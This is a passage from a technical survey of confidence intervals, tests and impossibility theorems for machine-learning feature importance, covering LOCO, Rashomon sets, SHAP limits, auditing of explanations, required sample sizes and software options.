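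These intervals are harder to justify, because each patient now influences which features every minipatch is likely to contain, including minipatches that leave that patient out. The coverage theorem applies only to regression with squared error and bounded outcomes. It also requires the number of observations to be much larger than $m^{8(T-1)}$, where $m$ is the typical number of features in a minipatch and $T$ is the number of rounds. The simulations with 50 features use $m=15$ and $T=5$, so they would need far more than $15^{32}$, or about $4\times10^{37}$, observations. *LOCO-AdaMP* calls the requirement mild because $m$ need only grow with the logarithm of the number of features. The requirement is probably far stricter than necessary, but as it stands, the theorem doesn't guarantee the intervals' coverage at realistic sample sizes.

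In simulations with 200 to 2,000 observations, coverage of the 90% intervals was close to 90% in most settings and lower in a few, partly because the targets had to be estimated. The method detected weak signals more often than earlier versions of LOCO did, and reported a useless feature less than 10% of the time.

On gene-activity data from the brains of 507 people, the adaptive ensemble predicted cognitive scores with 20–30% less error than the other LOCO models. Across ten random splits, it selected the same two of 86 genes every time and a third gene once. LOCO with a data split, floodgate and three other methods selected no genes in up to five of the splits. This stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two training sets, each containing 70% of the people, shared about 70% of their members.

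The adaptive score also measures something narrower than ordinary LOCO does. To remove a gene, the method drops the minipatches that contain it but keeps the sampling probabilities learned while the gene was available. If the hospital had never measured the gene, the method might have sampled a substitute more often.

### All the good models at once

Another approach is to describe every model that predicts well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure a model's reliance on a feature as its error after shuffling the feature's values divided by its ordinary error, so a value of 1 means no reliance. They define a *Rashomon set* as all models in a chosen class whose error exceeds that of a reference model by at most a chosen tolerance. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the set.

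For linear models in the two-feature example, with $f$ as the reference and a tolerance of 0.05, this range is 1.52 to 5.14 for $X_1$ and 0.98 to 1.43 for $X_2$. Every good linear model relies on $X_1$, but some don't rely on $X_2$. An interval for $g$ alone couldn't show this. The range depends heavily on the tolerance. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 lowers the upper end for $X_2$ from 1.43 to 1.09.

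Fisher and colleagues prove finite-sample bounds for this range, some of which hold only if the class of models is not too complex. The guarantee applies to the chosen class and tolerance, and extends to an unknown model only if some good model in the class relies on the feature to the same degree. On that assumption, they studied COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. They looked for models that reproduced the scores fairly accurately and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors. Calculating the range for neural networks remained an open problem.

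Marx and colleagues use statistical theory to make the set large enough to contain the true model with, say, 95% probability, and report the range of explanations within it. Whenever the set contains the true model, the range contains that model's explanation, whichever explanation method is used. This guarantee requires the true model to belong to the chosen class, whereas model class reliance can still describe a class that doesn't contain it.

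A Rashomon set can change greatly with the data. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 *bootstrap* samples (rows sampled with replacement) from a simulated dataset of 124 observations. The number of good decision trees ranged from ten to over ten thousand across the samples. In one sample, the importance of a feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good trees, and in another from 0.33 to 0.36. Two researchers with these different samples could therefore disagree about whether the feature is optional or essential.

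Their remedy is to combine the samples. They find all the good models for each bootstrap sample, calculate the feature's importance in each model, and average the resulting distributions so that each sample counts equally. For any chosen value, the estimated share of importances at or below it is within $t$ of the share from unlimited resampling, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of bootstrap samples is at least

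$$\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

For $t=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is 738. The bound covers only the error from stopping the resampling early, not the error from having 124 observations that happen to be unrepresentative. A separate theorem connects the result to the true data-generating process, but it assumes that models close to the truth in error are also close in importance. When features are correlated, the link between error and importance can be weak. For example, $g$ has an excess error of 0.05 but a shuffle score of 0.45.

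In simulations, ranges that Donnelly and colleagues computed from one training set contained 95% of the true model's importances on new datasets. They then looked for genes that predict how active HIV is in infected cells. A little-studied gene, LINC00486, had positive importance in 78.4% of the combined distribution, more than any other gene, but this percentage is not the probability that the gene matters. The cells came from only two donors, and resampling them can't show how much the result would change with cells from other people.

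### Average the models or the explanations?

Donnelly and colleagues score each model separately and then combine the scores. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* compares this with averaging the models' predictions first and then explaining the averaged model. For LOCO, the error in the estimated importance comes largely from how far the trained models fall short of the best possible ones. If one model predicts 0.2 too high for a patient and another 0.2 too low, each has an excess squared error of 0.04. Averaging their predictions removes this excess, but averaging their importance scores does not.

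Real models share some of their errors, and averaging their predictions does not remove an error that all of them share. If $B$ models have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, averaging reduces the excess error from variation between models to a fraction $\rho+(1-\rho)/B$ of its original size. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, that fraction is 55%.

In simulations with 20 features, explaining the averaged model gave more accurate LOCO scores for both random forests and neural networks. The same was true of SAGE, a Shapley-based measure of how much features contribute to accuracy. The gain was larger when the models came from different bootstrap samples than when they differed only in their random seeds. When only the seeds differed, neural networks gained more than random forests.

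In theory, scoring the average of several models should give about the same result as averaging their separate scores when features are shuffled or redrawn, because the same model makes both predictions and its excess error cancels out. But the two results can still differ for a useless feature. The shuffle score of $X_2$ is 0.11 for the average of $f$ and $g$, while the average of their separate scores is 0.225.

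The researchers also used ten boosted-tree models to predict body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 people. The averaged model explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for a typical single model. Two proteins related to insulin had clearly positive importance in the averaged model, but their error bars largely overlapped zero in the averaged explanations. The error bars show one standard deviation across five folds of the data, not confidence intervals.

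A researcher who wants to learn about the population should therefore average the models before computing LOCO or SAGE scores. The average of the separate scores is still the right estimate of how models from this training procedure typically use a feature. If the hospital uses only one of the ten models, neither number describes that model.

### Testing an algorithm instead of a model

A fitted model's error is easy to estimate from data it hasn't seen. Luo and Barber (2024) prove in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that testing how well a training algorithm performs on average over new training sets of a given size is far harder. They consider *black-box tests* that are valid for every algorithm and every data distribution. These tests can run the algorithm any number of times, on real or invented data, but can't use its code.

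A rare type of patient can make an algorithm's average error hard to estimate. An algorithm might produce perfect models unless the training data include a patient of this type, in which case its models are always wrong. If about 0.07% of the population are of this type, half of all training sets of 1,000 patients include at least one, so the algorithm's average error is 50%. A hospital with 1,000 patients has an even chance of having none, and the algorithm would then look perfect. Inventing patients doesn't help, because there are infinitely many types to try.

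Now suppose the hospital wants to show that an algorithm's average error is below 50%, with at most a 5% chance of a wrong conclusion. It can approve an algorithm that looks perfect at most 10% of the time, because otherwise it would approve this bad one too often. An algorithm that really is perfect therefore also passes at most 10% of the time. Each additional 1,000 patients halves the chance of missing the rare type, so the limit rises to 20% with 2,000 patients, 40% with 3,000 and 80% with 4,000.

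In general, if $N$ cases are available and the claim concerns training sets of size $n$, then apart from a small correction

$$\text{power}\le\alpha\left(1+\frac{\tau-R}{R_{\max}-\tau}\right)^{N/n}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the test's error rate, $R$ is the algorithm's average error, $\tau$ is the threshold it should stay below, and $R_{\max}$ is the error of the worst possible model. If the worst model is always wrong, the hospital needs at least 24 times as many patients as the algorithm trains on to show with 80% power that an algorithm with an average error of 10% stays below 20%. If errors have no upper limit, the power of such a test cannot exceed $\alpha$.

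For right-or-wrong predictions, a simple test nearly reaches the limit, so cross-validation and simulated data can't improve much on it. The hospital divides its data into separate batches. For each batch, it trains a model on all but one case and tests it on the remaining one. With 24,000 patients, the hospital could make a claim about training on 1,000, but it would presumably prefer to use a model trained on all 24,000.

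The same problem affects claims about how an algorithm uses a feature. Training with and without a gene amounts to comparing two algorithms, and Luo and Barber prove a similar limit for such comparisons. As in the earlier example, an algorithm might use the gene well in ordinary training sets but disastrously in those that include the rare patient. If a gene raises average accuracy by four percentage points and the largest possible gain is 100 points, a test with 80% power needs a dataset about 71 times the size of the training set. When comparing two fitted models, 1,000 test patients can be enough to detect the same gain.

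Assuming that the algorithm is stable helps only if the assumption is very strong. Let $\beta$ be the average change in the error on a new case when the analyst removes one of the $n$ training cases. For an algorithm without randomness, Luo and Barber show that the average gap between a fitted model's error and the algorithm's error is at most $2n\beta$. With 1,000 training cases and $\beta=0.00001$, the gap is at most 0.02, so an analyst who tests one model learns nearly as much about the algorithm as about the model. But if errors lie between 0 and 1 and the analyst can assume only that $\beta$ is at most 0.002, the limit on power is the same as with no stability assumption, because a thousand changes of 0.002 can add up to a completely different model.

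Each patient appears in so few minipatches that a minipatch ensemble can be stable enough by design for its score to approach the average over training sets as the data grow. But the confidence interval also narrows, and it can shrink faster than the gap between the score and that average. Gan and colleagues therefore need their extra assumption for the interval to cover the average.

The analyst can't simply test whether an unfamiliar algorithm is stable. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (2024) proves limits on the power of such tests, including a further limit when the analyst can query the fitted models only so many times. The analyst therefore needs a mathematical proof that the algorithm is stable. Such proofs exist for ridge regression and for averages over many resampled datasets, but the analyst still has to check that the proved $\beta$ is much smaller than $1/n$.

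## What has been proved impossible?

The limits on testing a training algorithm belong to a larger group of theorems showing that some guarantees are impossible. Each theorem holds only under certain conditions, so it does not rule out methods that break one of them. An analyst can therefore use these theorems to identify which assumptions are unavoidable.

### No assumption-free test of what a gene adds

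Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a gene adds any information about a patient's outcome beyond what the other genes provide. The null hypothesis is that the gene and the outcome are conditionally independent given the other genes. Ideally, the test would report a useless gene at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that if the levels of the other genes are continuous, any such test also reports a useful gene at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting genes at random 5% of the time.

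*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives a short proof of a closely related version:

1. Take any distribution in which the gene matters, and draw 10 billion imaginary patients from it.
2. Treat these patients as the whole population. Because the levels are continuous, no two patients have the same levels of the other genes. Those levels therefore identify the patient, and with the patient the outcome. The gene of interest adds nothing, so the null hypothesis is true in this population.
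3. A valid test therefore reports the gene in at most 5% of samples from this population.
4. A random sample of 1,000 of these patients looks exactly like 1,000 fresh draws from the original distribution, unless it includes the same patient twice. With $n$ draws from $M$ patients, the chance of this is at most $n(n-1)/2M$, here 0.005%.
5. The test therefore reports the gene in at most 5.005% of samples from the original distribution. A larger imaginary population removes even this small excess.

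The imaginary population is a finite list, but Shah and Peters's proof also covers tests that only need to be valid for continuous distributions. It hides one variable in the far digits of another. If no instrument measures a gene's level beyond the tenth decimal place, we can write the level of a second gene into the digits from the thirtieth place onwards. The data look the same, but anyone who could read every digit of the first gene's level would also know the second's. Adding a little noise makes the distribution continuous again.

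*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which $C$ is a normal variable, and $A$ and $B$ each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of $C$ plus independent noise with variance 1. $A$ and $B$ have a correlation of about 0.89, and $C$ looks irrelevant to both. But for someone who knows $C$ exactly, $A$ adds no information about $B$.

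People who use these tests can reasonably assume that no information is hidden in the thirtieth decimal place of their data. The theorem shows only that they need some assumption of this sort. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* mentions a test whose error rate approaches 5% as the data grow, even without smoothness assumptions. However, Shah and Peters show that no sample size is large enough for all distributions at once unless the test is powerless, so the hospital can't know whether 1,000 patients are enough.

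The theorem also applies to confidence limits for a feature's importance to the best possible predictor. If a gene adds no information, its importance is zero, so a valid 95% lower limit can exceed zero at most 5% of the time. Reporting the gene whenever the limit exceeds zero is therefore a valid test of conditional independence. If the limit is valid for every distribution, the theorem implies that this test will find a useful gene at most 5% of the time. This is why Williamson and colleagues need models that learn fast enough, and why floodgate needs the model-X assumption.

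### Why LOCO and AICO escape

In the population of 10 billion imaginary patients, the best possible predictor doesn't need the gene because it can look up each patient's outcome. LOCO compares two models that the hospital has already trained, which can't do this. Their errors on the imaginary patients are practically the same as under the original distribution, and so is the median difference between their errors. If LOCO reports the gene in both cases, both reports are correct. AICO also avoids the impossibility result because it measures how masking a feature changes the error of a fixed model.

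In the thirtieth-decimal example, a linear model that predicts $B$ from $C$ has a mean squared error of 9.25. Adding $A$ reduces the error to about 1.89, and LOCO would correctly show a large improvement. The best possible predictor uses the thirtieth digit of $C$ and has an error of 1 with or without $A$. LOCO's result describes the two linear models, and more data would not make it a distribution-free claim about the population.

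### A rare loss can hide from the sample

Shah and Peters trace impossibility results in statistics back to Bahadur and Savage, who showed in 1956 that there is no useful test of whether a mean is zero if the distribution can be anything.

Suppose dropping a gene from a model raises the error by 0.5 on average. Now suppose the population changes so that for one patient in 100,000, dropping the gene lowers the error by 100,000. The mean falls from 0.5 to about −0.5. But 99% of samples of 1,000 patients include none of these rare cases, and those samples look just like samples from the original population. A valid test at the 5% level can report a positive mean in at most 5% of samples from the changed population, so it can report one in at most 5%/0.99, or about 5.05%, of samples from the original. Making the cases rarer and their effect larger brings this limit down toward 5%.

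The median doesn't have this problem, because changing one patient in 100,000 hardly affects which value is in the middle. Limiting the losses also helps, because if every difference in error lies between −1 and 1, that change can move the mean by at most 0.00002. This is why LOCO's finite-sample intervals are for medians or for means of bounded errors. The usual interval of two standard errors becomes accurate as the sample grows for any distribution with a finite, nonzero variance, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them. An analyst can often name a limit on the losses; for example, a lender can't lose more than the amount owed on a loan.

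Assuming bounded data doesn't solve the problem for tests of conditional independence, because Shah and Peters's theorem holds even when every variable is bounded. The two populations in the example differ in only one patient in 100,000, but Shah and Peters prove that some distributions in which a feature matters are well separated from every distribution in which it doesn't (a null distribution). For each null distribution, there is an event whose probability differs by at least about 1/24. A test could therefore tell the two distributions apart if the analyst named the null distribution in advance, but no test can do this for all null distributions at once.

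### What restores power

The theorem applies only when the other features are continuous. With discrete features such as smoking, the hospital can still shuffle the gene's values among patients who match on all the other features, but this helps only if there are such patients. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* includes an exercise showing that the power is at most 5% plus the probability that at least two patients match. With 30 independent yes-or-no features, each split evenly, there are about a billion equally likely combinations. Among 1,000 patients the chance of any match is about 0.05%, so the power is at most 5.05%.

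If the distributions change smoothly with the other features, the analyst can treat similar patients as if they matched. An established method divides the range of the other features into bins and shuffles within each bin. A bin fixed in advance may hold most of the patients or none. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) lets the analyst choose the bins after looking at the other features, but not the gene or the outcome.

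Suppose the only other feature is age. The hospital sorts 1,000 patients by age, pairs neighbours, and counts the pairs in which the patient with the higher gene level also has the higher blood sugar. If the gene adds nothing and both patients in a pair are the same age, the pair has a 50% chance of being counted. A count of 280 out of 500 then has a p-value of about 0.004.

Since the ages in a pair differ slightly, the error rate is only approximately 5%. Chen and colleagues prove that the excess is at most

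$$4\sum_k d_k(\text{gene})\,d_k(\text{blood sugar}).$$

Here $d_k(\text{gene})$ is the *total variation distance* between the gene's distributions at the two ages in pair $k$, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. The other factor is the same distance for blood sugar. If ages are spread evenly over a range of length 1 and neither distance exceeds the age gap, the bound is typically about 0.4 percentage points. It rises to 10 percentage points if the distributions can change five times as fast with age. Because the formula multiplies the distances, the error rate stays close to 5% if either the gene or blood sugar changes slowly enough with age.

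Using pairs reduces power surprisingly little. Chen and colleagues analyse a model with normal noise in which the other features shift both the gene and the outcome. For weak effects, a test with bins of $m$ patients has $\sqrt{(m-1)/m}$ times the signal-to-noise ratio of the best possible test. For pairs this is 71%, so the hospital needs about twice as many patients as it would with the best test. Bins of ten would raise the figure to 95%, but would also group patients who differ more in age.

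None of this contradicts Shah and Peters. Chen and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the distributions, the average product of the two distances shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but this can happen arbitrarily slowly. The bound sums these products over all pairs, so it may not shrink at all. The method also needs close neighbours. As before, halving the range of each of 30 independent genes creates about a billion cells, so two of the 1,000 patients will rarely share one.

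Hore, Soloff and colleagues (2026), in *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity*, assume a monotone relationship instead of a smooth one. Suppose the probability that a patient's blood sugar exceeds any given level never falls with age. The hospital pairs younger patients who carry a gene variant with older patients who don't, without looking at their blood sugar. If blood sugar doesn't depend on the variant once age is accounted for, the younger patient in each pair has the higher blood sugar at most half of the time. If the younger patient has the higher blood sugar in nine of ten pairs, the p-value is $11/1024$, about 1.1%.

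This test is valid at any sample size, even when the ages in a pair are far apart. A small p-value could also mean that blood sugar doesn't rise with age, so doctors need good grounds for assuming that it does. With several other features, one patient in a pair must be at least as high as the other on every one. If the features are independent, this is true of one pair in 16 with five features and about one pair in 537 million with 30.

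Shah and Peters's own remedy is the generalized covariance measure (GCM), the test for correlated prediction errors. It uses two models, one for the gene and one for the outcome, and its bias comes mainly from the product of their errors. The test therefore mainly requires that the product of the models' mean squared errors shrink faster than $1/n$. With 10,000 patients and noise of variance 1, both mean squared errors should be well below 0.01, although one very good model can make up for a poor one. Predicting well is a more familiar task than guessing the whole distribution of the data, but the hospital still can't verify that its models are good enough.

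### Why these tests fail on ordinary data

Tests of conditional independence often report too many useless features, even when nothing is hidden in the far decimals. To find the cause, He and colleagues studied a family of tests that use *kernels*, formulas for how similar two cases are. GCM is nearly a special case of these tests. They prove that a test with real power could be valid at any sample size if the analyst knew the exact averages that these tests estimate by regression, so the difficulty lies entirely in the regressions.

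Suppose the predictions of the gene and the outcome are both wrong by 0.1, in the same direction for the same patients, and the noise in each has variance 1. The average product of the prediction errors is then 0.01 instead of zero. At the 5% level, GCM would flag a useless gene about 6% of the time with 1,000 test patients, 17% with 10,000, and 88% with 100,000. Sample splitting doesn't solve this, because two models trained on separate data can still make similar mistakes. To keep this rate near 5%, the regressions have to become more accurate as the test set grows.

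In one simulation by He and colleagues, the false-positive rate was 21% when the regressions and the test for leftover dependence used the same coordinate of the other features, and 10% when they used different coordinates. Both rates are well above the customary 5%.

The choice of kernel also creates a conflict between power and control of false positives. If a gene raises blood sugar in younger patients and lowers it equally in older ones, the correlation between the prediction errors can average zero, and GCM misses the effect. A kernel that compares patients of similar ages can detect it. He et al. suggest choosing the kernel's width on separate data to maximize power, but this tends to favour widths at which the regression errors look like a real signal. With 200 training cases, the false-positive rate rose sharply at some widths, but it stayed under control with 1,000.

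### SHAP scores and the model's behaviour nearby

Even without uncertainty about the population, exact scores for a known model may fail to answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction on the background data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one.

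Consider a loan model that uses only income. The applicant earns \$50,000, and the background data contain two people, who earn \$20,000 and \$80,000. The model gives the applicant an approval probability of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 and 0.6. The average for the background data is 0.4, so the applicant's SHAP score for income is 0.2. This score depends only on the model's outputs at those three incomes, so it would be the same whether the approval probability rose or fell just above \$50,000. If the model gave the person who earns \$80,000 a probability of 1, the score would be zero, even if a small raise would greatly increase the applicant's approval probability.

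Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose a user wants to distinguish models that rise near the applicant from models that fall there, using only a complete and linear score. If the user's rule recognizes every rising model with at least 80% probability, it also mistakes some falling models for rising ones about 80% of the time or more. In the worst case, the rule is no better than guessing. The same is true for any other pair of local behaviours, such as changing and staying flat.

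The theorem assumes that features are continuous, that some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of models includes functions made of a few straight pieces. Common neural networks meet the last condition, but linear models don't, and their slopes can be recovered exactly from the scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether SHAP also fails on networks trained on real data, which may not be worst cases. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used each method's scores to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients, which measure the model's slope at the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method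 was close to guessing on images.

These experiments probably understate how well SHAP can perform, because they use a positive score to predict that increasing the feature raises the output. But if a model's approval probability rises steadily with income, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative SHAP score, even though a raise would help. A careful user would first check whether the applicant's income is above or below average. This may also explain why Integrated Gradients did better when its baseline was the lowest value of each feature, since no applicant can be below that. The theorem is unaffected because it covers every rule based on the scores.

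The defender can also point out that SHAP is only meant to divide up the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, and the theorem doesn't show that it fails to do this. However, people use the scores to draw conclusions about what would happen if something changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result.

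A user can find out how a model behaves near an input by querying it there. Suppose the model's output never changes faster than the feature does, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when the feature moves by up to 0.05. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random queries detect such a change 92% of the time and never raise a false alarm. For ten features moving together, the user needs roughly 20,000 queries. Gradients also give reliable answers, but only about very small changes.

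Bilodeau and colleagues describe a theorem by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) about LIME and other methods that fit a simple function near the input. For every such method, there is some neighbourhood where the explanation doesn't match the model. For example, if a model squares its input, the best straight line close to 1 is $2x-1$. At 1.1 the line gives 1.20 and the model gives 1.21, but at −1 the line gives −3 and the model gives 1. A line fitted over the whole range from −1 to 1 is flat, which is wrong near 1. No single line suits every neighbourhood, but the user can still choose the neighbourhood that suits the question.

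### No perfect ranking of correlated features

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with how much each model relies on its features, stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained, and complete, in a new sense of the word, if it puts every pair of features in order.

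A feature ranking can't be both faithful and stable if models of similar quality rank the features differently. In the two-feature example, raising the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ to 0.99 gives the models $x_1$ and $0.99x_2$ almost equal errors, 1 and 1.02. A faithful ranking must put $X_1$ first for the first model and $X_2$ first for the second, so it can't be stable. The proof needs no other assumption, is four lines long, and has been checked with the software Lean.

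An analyst who needs a stable answer can report that the two features are tied, which gives up completeness, or explain an ensemble, which gives up faithfulness to each individual model. The paper proves that one ensemble method, DASH, offers a trade-off that no other can improve on in every respect. An analyst who only wants to explain one fixed model doesn't need stability, so the theorem doesn't apply to that ranking.

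### Checking explanations from a company you don't trust

The results so far assume that whoever computes the explanation is honest. But a company that screens job applicants, for example, controls both the model and the explanations, and it may want its decisions to look fair. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies whether outsiders can detect false explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations that many applicants received.

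Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat an explanation as a region around the applicant plus a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. Anchors have this form, and LIME and gradient explanations roughly do. The auditor chooses a tolerance, such as 5%, and wants to estimate the share of explanations whose rule disagrees with the model for more than 5% of the people in its region. They prove that the auditor needs more cases as the regions shrink, because checking a rule requires several other people in the same region.

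Suppose each region contains one person in a million, and the auditor has 10,000 cases. Only about 100 of the explanations will have another case in their region, and on average fewer than one will have two. The auditor can't tell from a single case whether a rule fails 1% of the time or 30% of the time. Regions this small are normal when there are many features. For example, a region that covers half the range of each of 30 independent features contains about one person in a billion.

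The auditor could settle for the average rate of disagreement. If all the regions are equally large, the 100 or so comparisons are enough for a rough estimate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer the threshold because an average can't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a matching positive result, that auditing is feasible when the regions are larger. But a company could make its regions tiny. If a region contains only the applicant, a rule that repeats the decision is perfectly accurate but gives no information about how the model treats anyone else. Passing the audit is therefore necessary for trust but not sufficient. The theorem doesn't cover SHAP, because a SHAP score doesn't come with a region or a rule that the auditor could check.

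The difficulty largely disappears if the auditor can query the model at chosen inputs, because about 60 random variations can then be enough to check a rule, as with anchors. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore recommend appointing an auditor with more access to the model. Companies may resist because their models are trade secrets, but without that access, applicants can't verify their explanations by comparing them.

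## How much data and computing do the guarantees need in practice?

LOCO and AICO can both use the sign test, and for this test an analyst can work out the required number of test cases in advance. Suppose removing a gene makes the hospital's predictions worse for 55% of patients and better for the other 45%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the true share were 50%, the share in a sample of $n$ patients would have a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt n$, and the test would reject the null hypothesis at 1.645 standard deviations above 50%. To clear that threshold 80% of the time, the true share has to lie another 0.842 standard deviations above it, so

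$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\times0.5+0.842\times\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 620.$$

If the hospital tests 100 genes and divides the 5% by 100, the 1.645 becomes 3.29 and the hospital needs about 1,700 patients. Two-sided tests need about 780 patients for one gene and 1,860 for 100 genes. These numbers count only test patients, so a hospital that trains its models on half of its data needs twice as many in total.

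Small effects increase the amount of data needed far more than extra tests do. At the 5% level, it takes about 150 patients to detect a gene that helps in 60% of cases, but about 15,500 to detect one that helps in 51%.

A finite-sample guarantee for the mean also requires a lot of data. If removing the gene raises the error by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a test based on the normal approximation needs about 275 patients for 80% power. A test based on Hoeffding's bound for differences between −1 and 1 needs about 7,600.

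### Significant but negligible

With very large test sets, almost any feature that a model uses will be statistically significant. AICO's main simulation, for example, had 500,000 test cases, which gives more than 80% power to detect a feature that helps in 50.2% of cases. The analyst therefore has to report the size of the effect and its interval as well as the p-value.

This can happen with much less data. An example in *xplainfi* uses 5,000 simulated observations, with an outcome of $2x_1+x_3$ plus a little noise. The feature $x_4$ is unrelated to everything else. The package refits a random forest without each feature in turn, and the LOCO p-value for $x_4$ is about $2\times10^{-33}$, even after correction for four tests. But its importance score is only 0.004, compared with 0.75 for $x_1$.

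The forest's default settings are a likely cause. At each split, the forest considers a random subset of the features, whose size is the square root of the total number, rounded down. Removing one of four features shrinks this subset from two to one, which makes the forest slightly worse even if the removed feature was useless. LOCO correctly detects that the two forests differ, even though $x_4$ contains no information.

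The same output can also mislead because the score for $x_1$, 0.75, lies outside its confidence interval of 1.05 to 1.29. The score is apparently the median rise in squared error, while the Wilcoxon interval is for the median of the averages of these rises over all pairs of cases. The two medians are equal if the rises are symmetrically distributed, but rises in squared error are usually skewed. The mean rise differs from both medians, since the best possible predictor's mean squared error would rise by 1.44 without $x_1$.

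### How the methods compare

In *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (2024), Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues compared 13 kinds of confidence interval for a model's prediction error on 19 problems. They had no method of their own to promote, whereas people who invent a method usually choose the data on which they compare it with its rivals. The results matter for feature importance because many importance scores are differences between prediction errors.

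Confidence intervals from cross-validation are often too narrow because they treat the errors from different folds as independent. The errors are correlated because the training sets overlap. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effect on up to 1,850 real datasets. The usual 95% intervals contained the target only about 55% of the time. Replacing the normal distribution with a t-distribution raised this to 70%, and the best of six constructions reached 87%.

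There is less neutral evidence on importance scores themselves. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) compares many methods, including one that it proposes, on simulated data with 1,000 observations. LOCO and the conditional predictive impact with knockoffs controlled false findings but had low power. Du and colleagues report a similar pattern for LOCO, whose 90% intervals for useless features covered the true value 94–99% of the time. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* found that estimates based on redrawing an important feature varied less than LOCO's estimates of the same quantity. This favours redrawing if the analyst can model the features well.

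In *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, Zhao and Williamson (2026) compared Williamson's population method with minipatch LOCO. They simulated 200 datasets, each with 1,000 observations and 60 features, two of which affected a yes-or-no outcome. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the importance of one of these two features to the best possible predictor.

| Model | Population method | Minipatch LOCO |
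|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (the correct form) | 88% | 92% |
| Linear regression | 90% | 58.5% |
| Random forests | 57.5% | At most 8% |

Minipatch LOCO has a different target, the importance of the feature to the trained ensemble, so we would expect some of its misses. But with random forests, its intervals also contained the average importance for that kind of ensemble at most 11% of the time. This doesn't contradict the coverage theorem, which requires the number of observations in a minipatch to grow more slowly than the square root of the total. These minipatches each had 800 of the 1,000 observations, and the square root of 1,000 is about 32.

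The population method's 57.5% is a more serious shortcoming, because the method targets the quantity in the table. With 1,000 observations, the forests probably did not approximate the best predictor closely enough. An analyst with real data would not know which row of the table applied.

Comparisons of power also need care because, as *LOCO-AdaMP* points out, different versions of LOCO test different null hypotheses. A version that reports more features may just have a null hypothesis that is easier to reject.

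### What the software offers

Only three of the nine packages that *xplainfi* compares in detail provide tests or intervals for importance scores: *xplainfi* itself; *vimp*, which implements the population method; and *fippy*, which provides them mainly for models that are already trained. The options for this in *xplainfi* differ greatly in reliability.

| Procedure | What it describes | Reliability |
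|---|---|---|
| Tests on case-by-case LOCO differences | Two trained models | Valid on independent test cases, but the Wilcoxon version needs symmetry |
| Conditional predictive impact | One trained model | Depends on the quality of the artificial copies |
| Nadeau–Bengio intervals | The training procedure | Better coverage than uncorrected intervals, but still imperfect |
| Uncorrected intervals over repeated splits | The training procedure | Not valid, included only for comparison |
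| Quantiles over repeated splits | The spread between splits | No stated coverage |

The package leaves out intervals for SAGE because nobody has established their coverage. Its Benjamini–Hochberg option adjusts the p-values but not the confidence limits printed beside them.

The Nadeau–Bengio correction allows for the overlap between training sets. With $J$ random splits, the usual formula divides the variance of the scores by $J$. The correction instead multiplies it by

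$$\frac1J+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}.$$

With ten splits and a third of the data in each test set, this factor is 0.6 instead of 0.1, so the standard error is about 2.4 times as large. Without the second term, an analyst could make the interval arbitrarily narrow by adding splits, even though this adds no data. According to *xplainfi*, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend 25 splits with 90% of the data used for training. For permutation importance, Molnar's team recommends 10 to 15.

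### The computing bill

The methods differ in how much of their computing goes to training models, running them and modelling the features. The table assumes 100 features and 10,000 test cases. The randomization tests use 2,000 redraws because 1,000 could not give a p-value below the corrected threshold of 0.0005.

| Method | Prediction models trained | Predictions | Models of the features |
|---|---|---|---|
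| AICO | 1 | 1 million | None |
| LOCO with one split | 101 | 1 million | None |
| Population method, five-fold cross-fitting | 505 | 1 million | None |
| Conditional predictive impact | 1 | 1 million | One generator of copies |
| Floodgate, two redraws | 1 | 2 million | 100 |
| Holdout randomization test | 1 | 2 billion | 100 |
| Conditional randomization test | 200,001 | Depends on the score | 100 |

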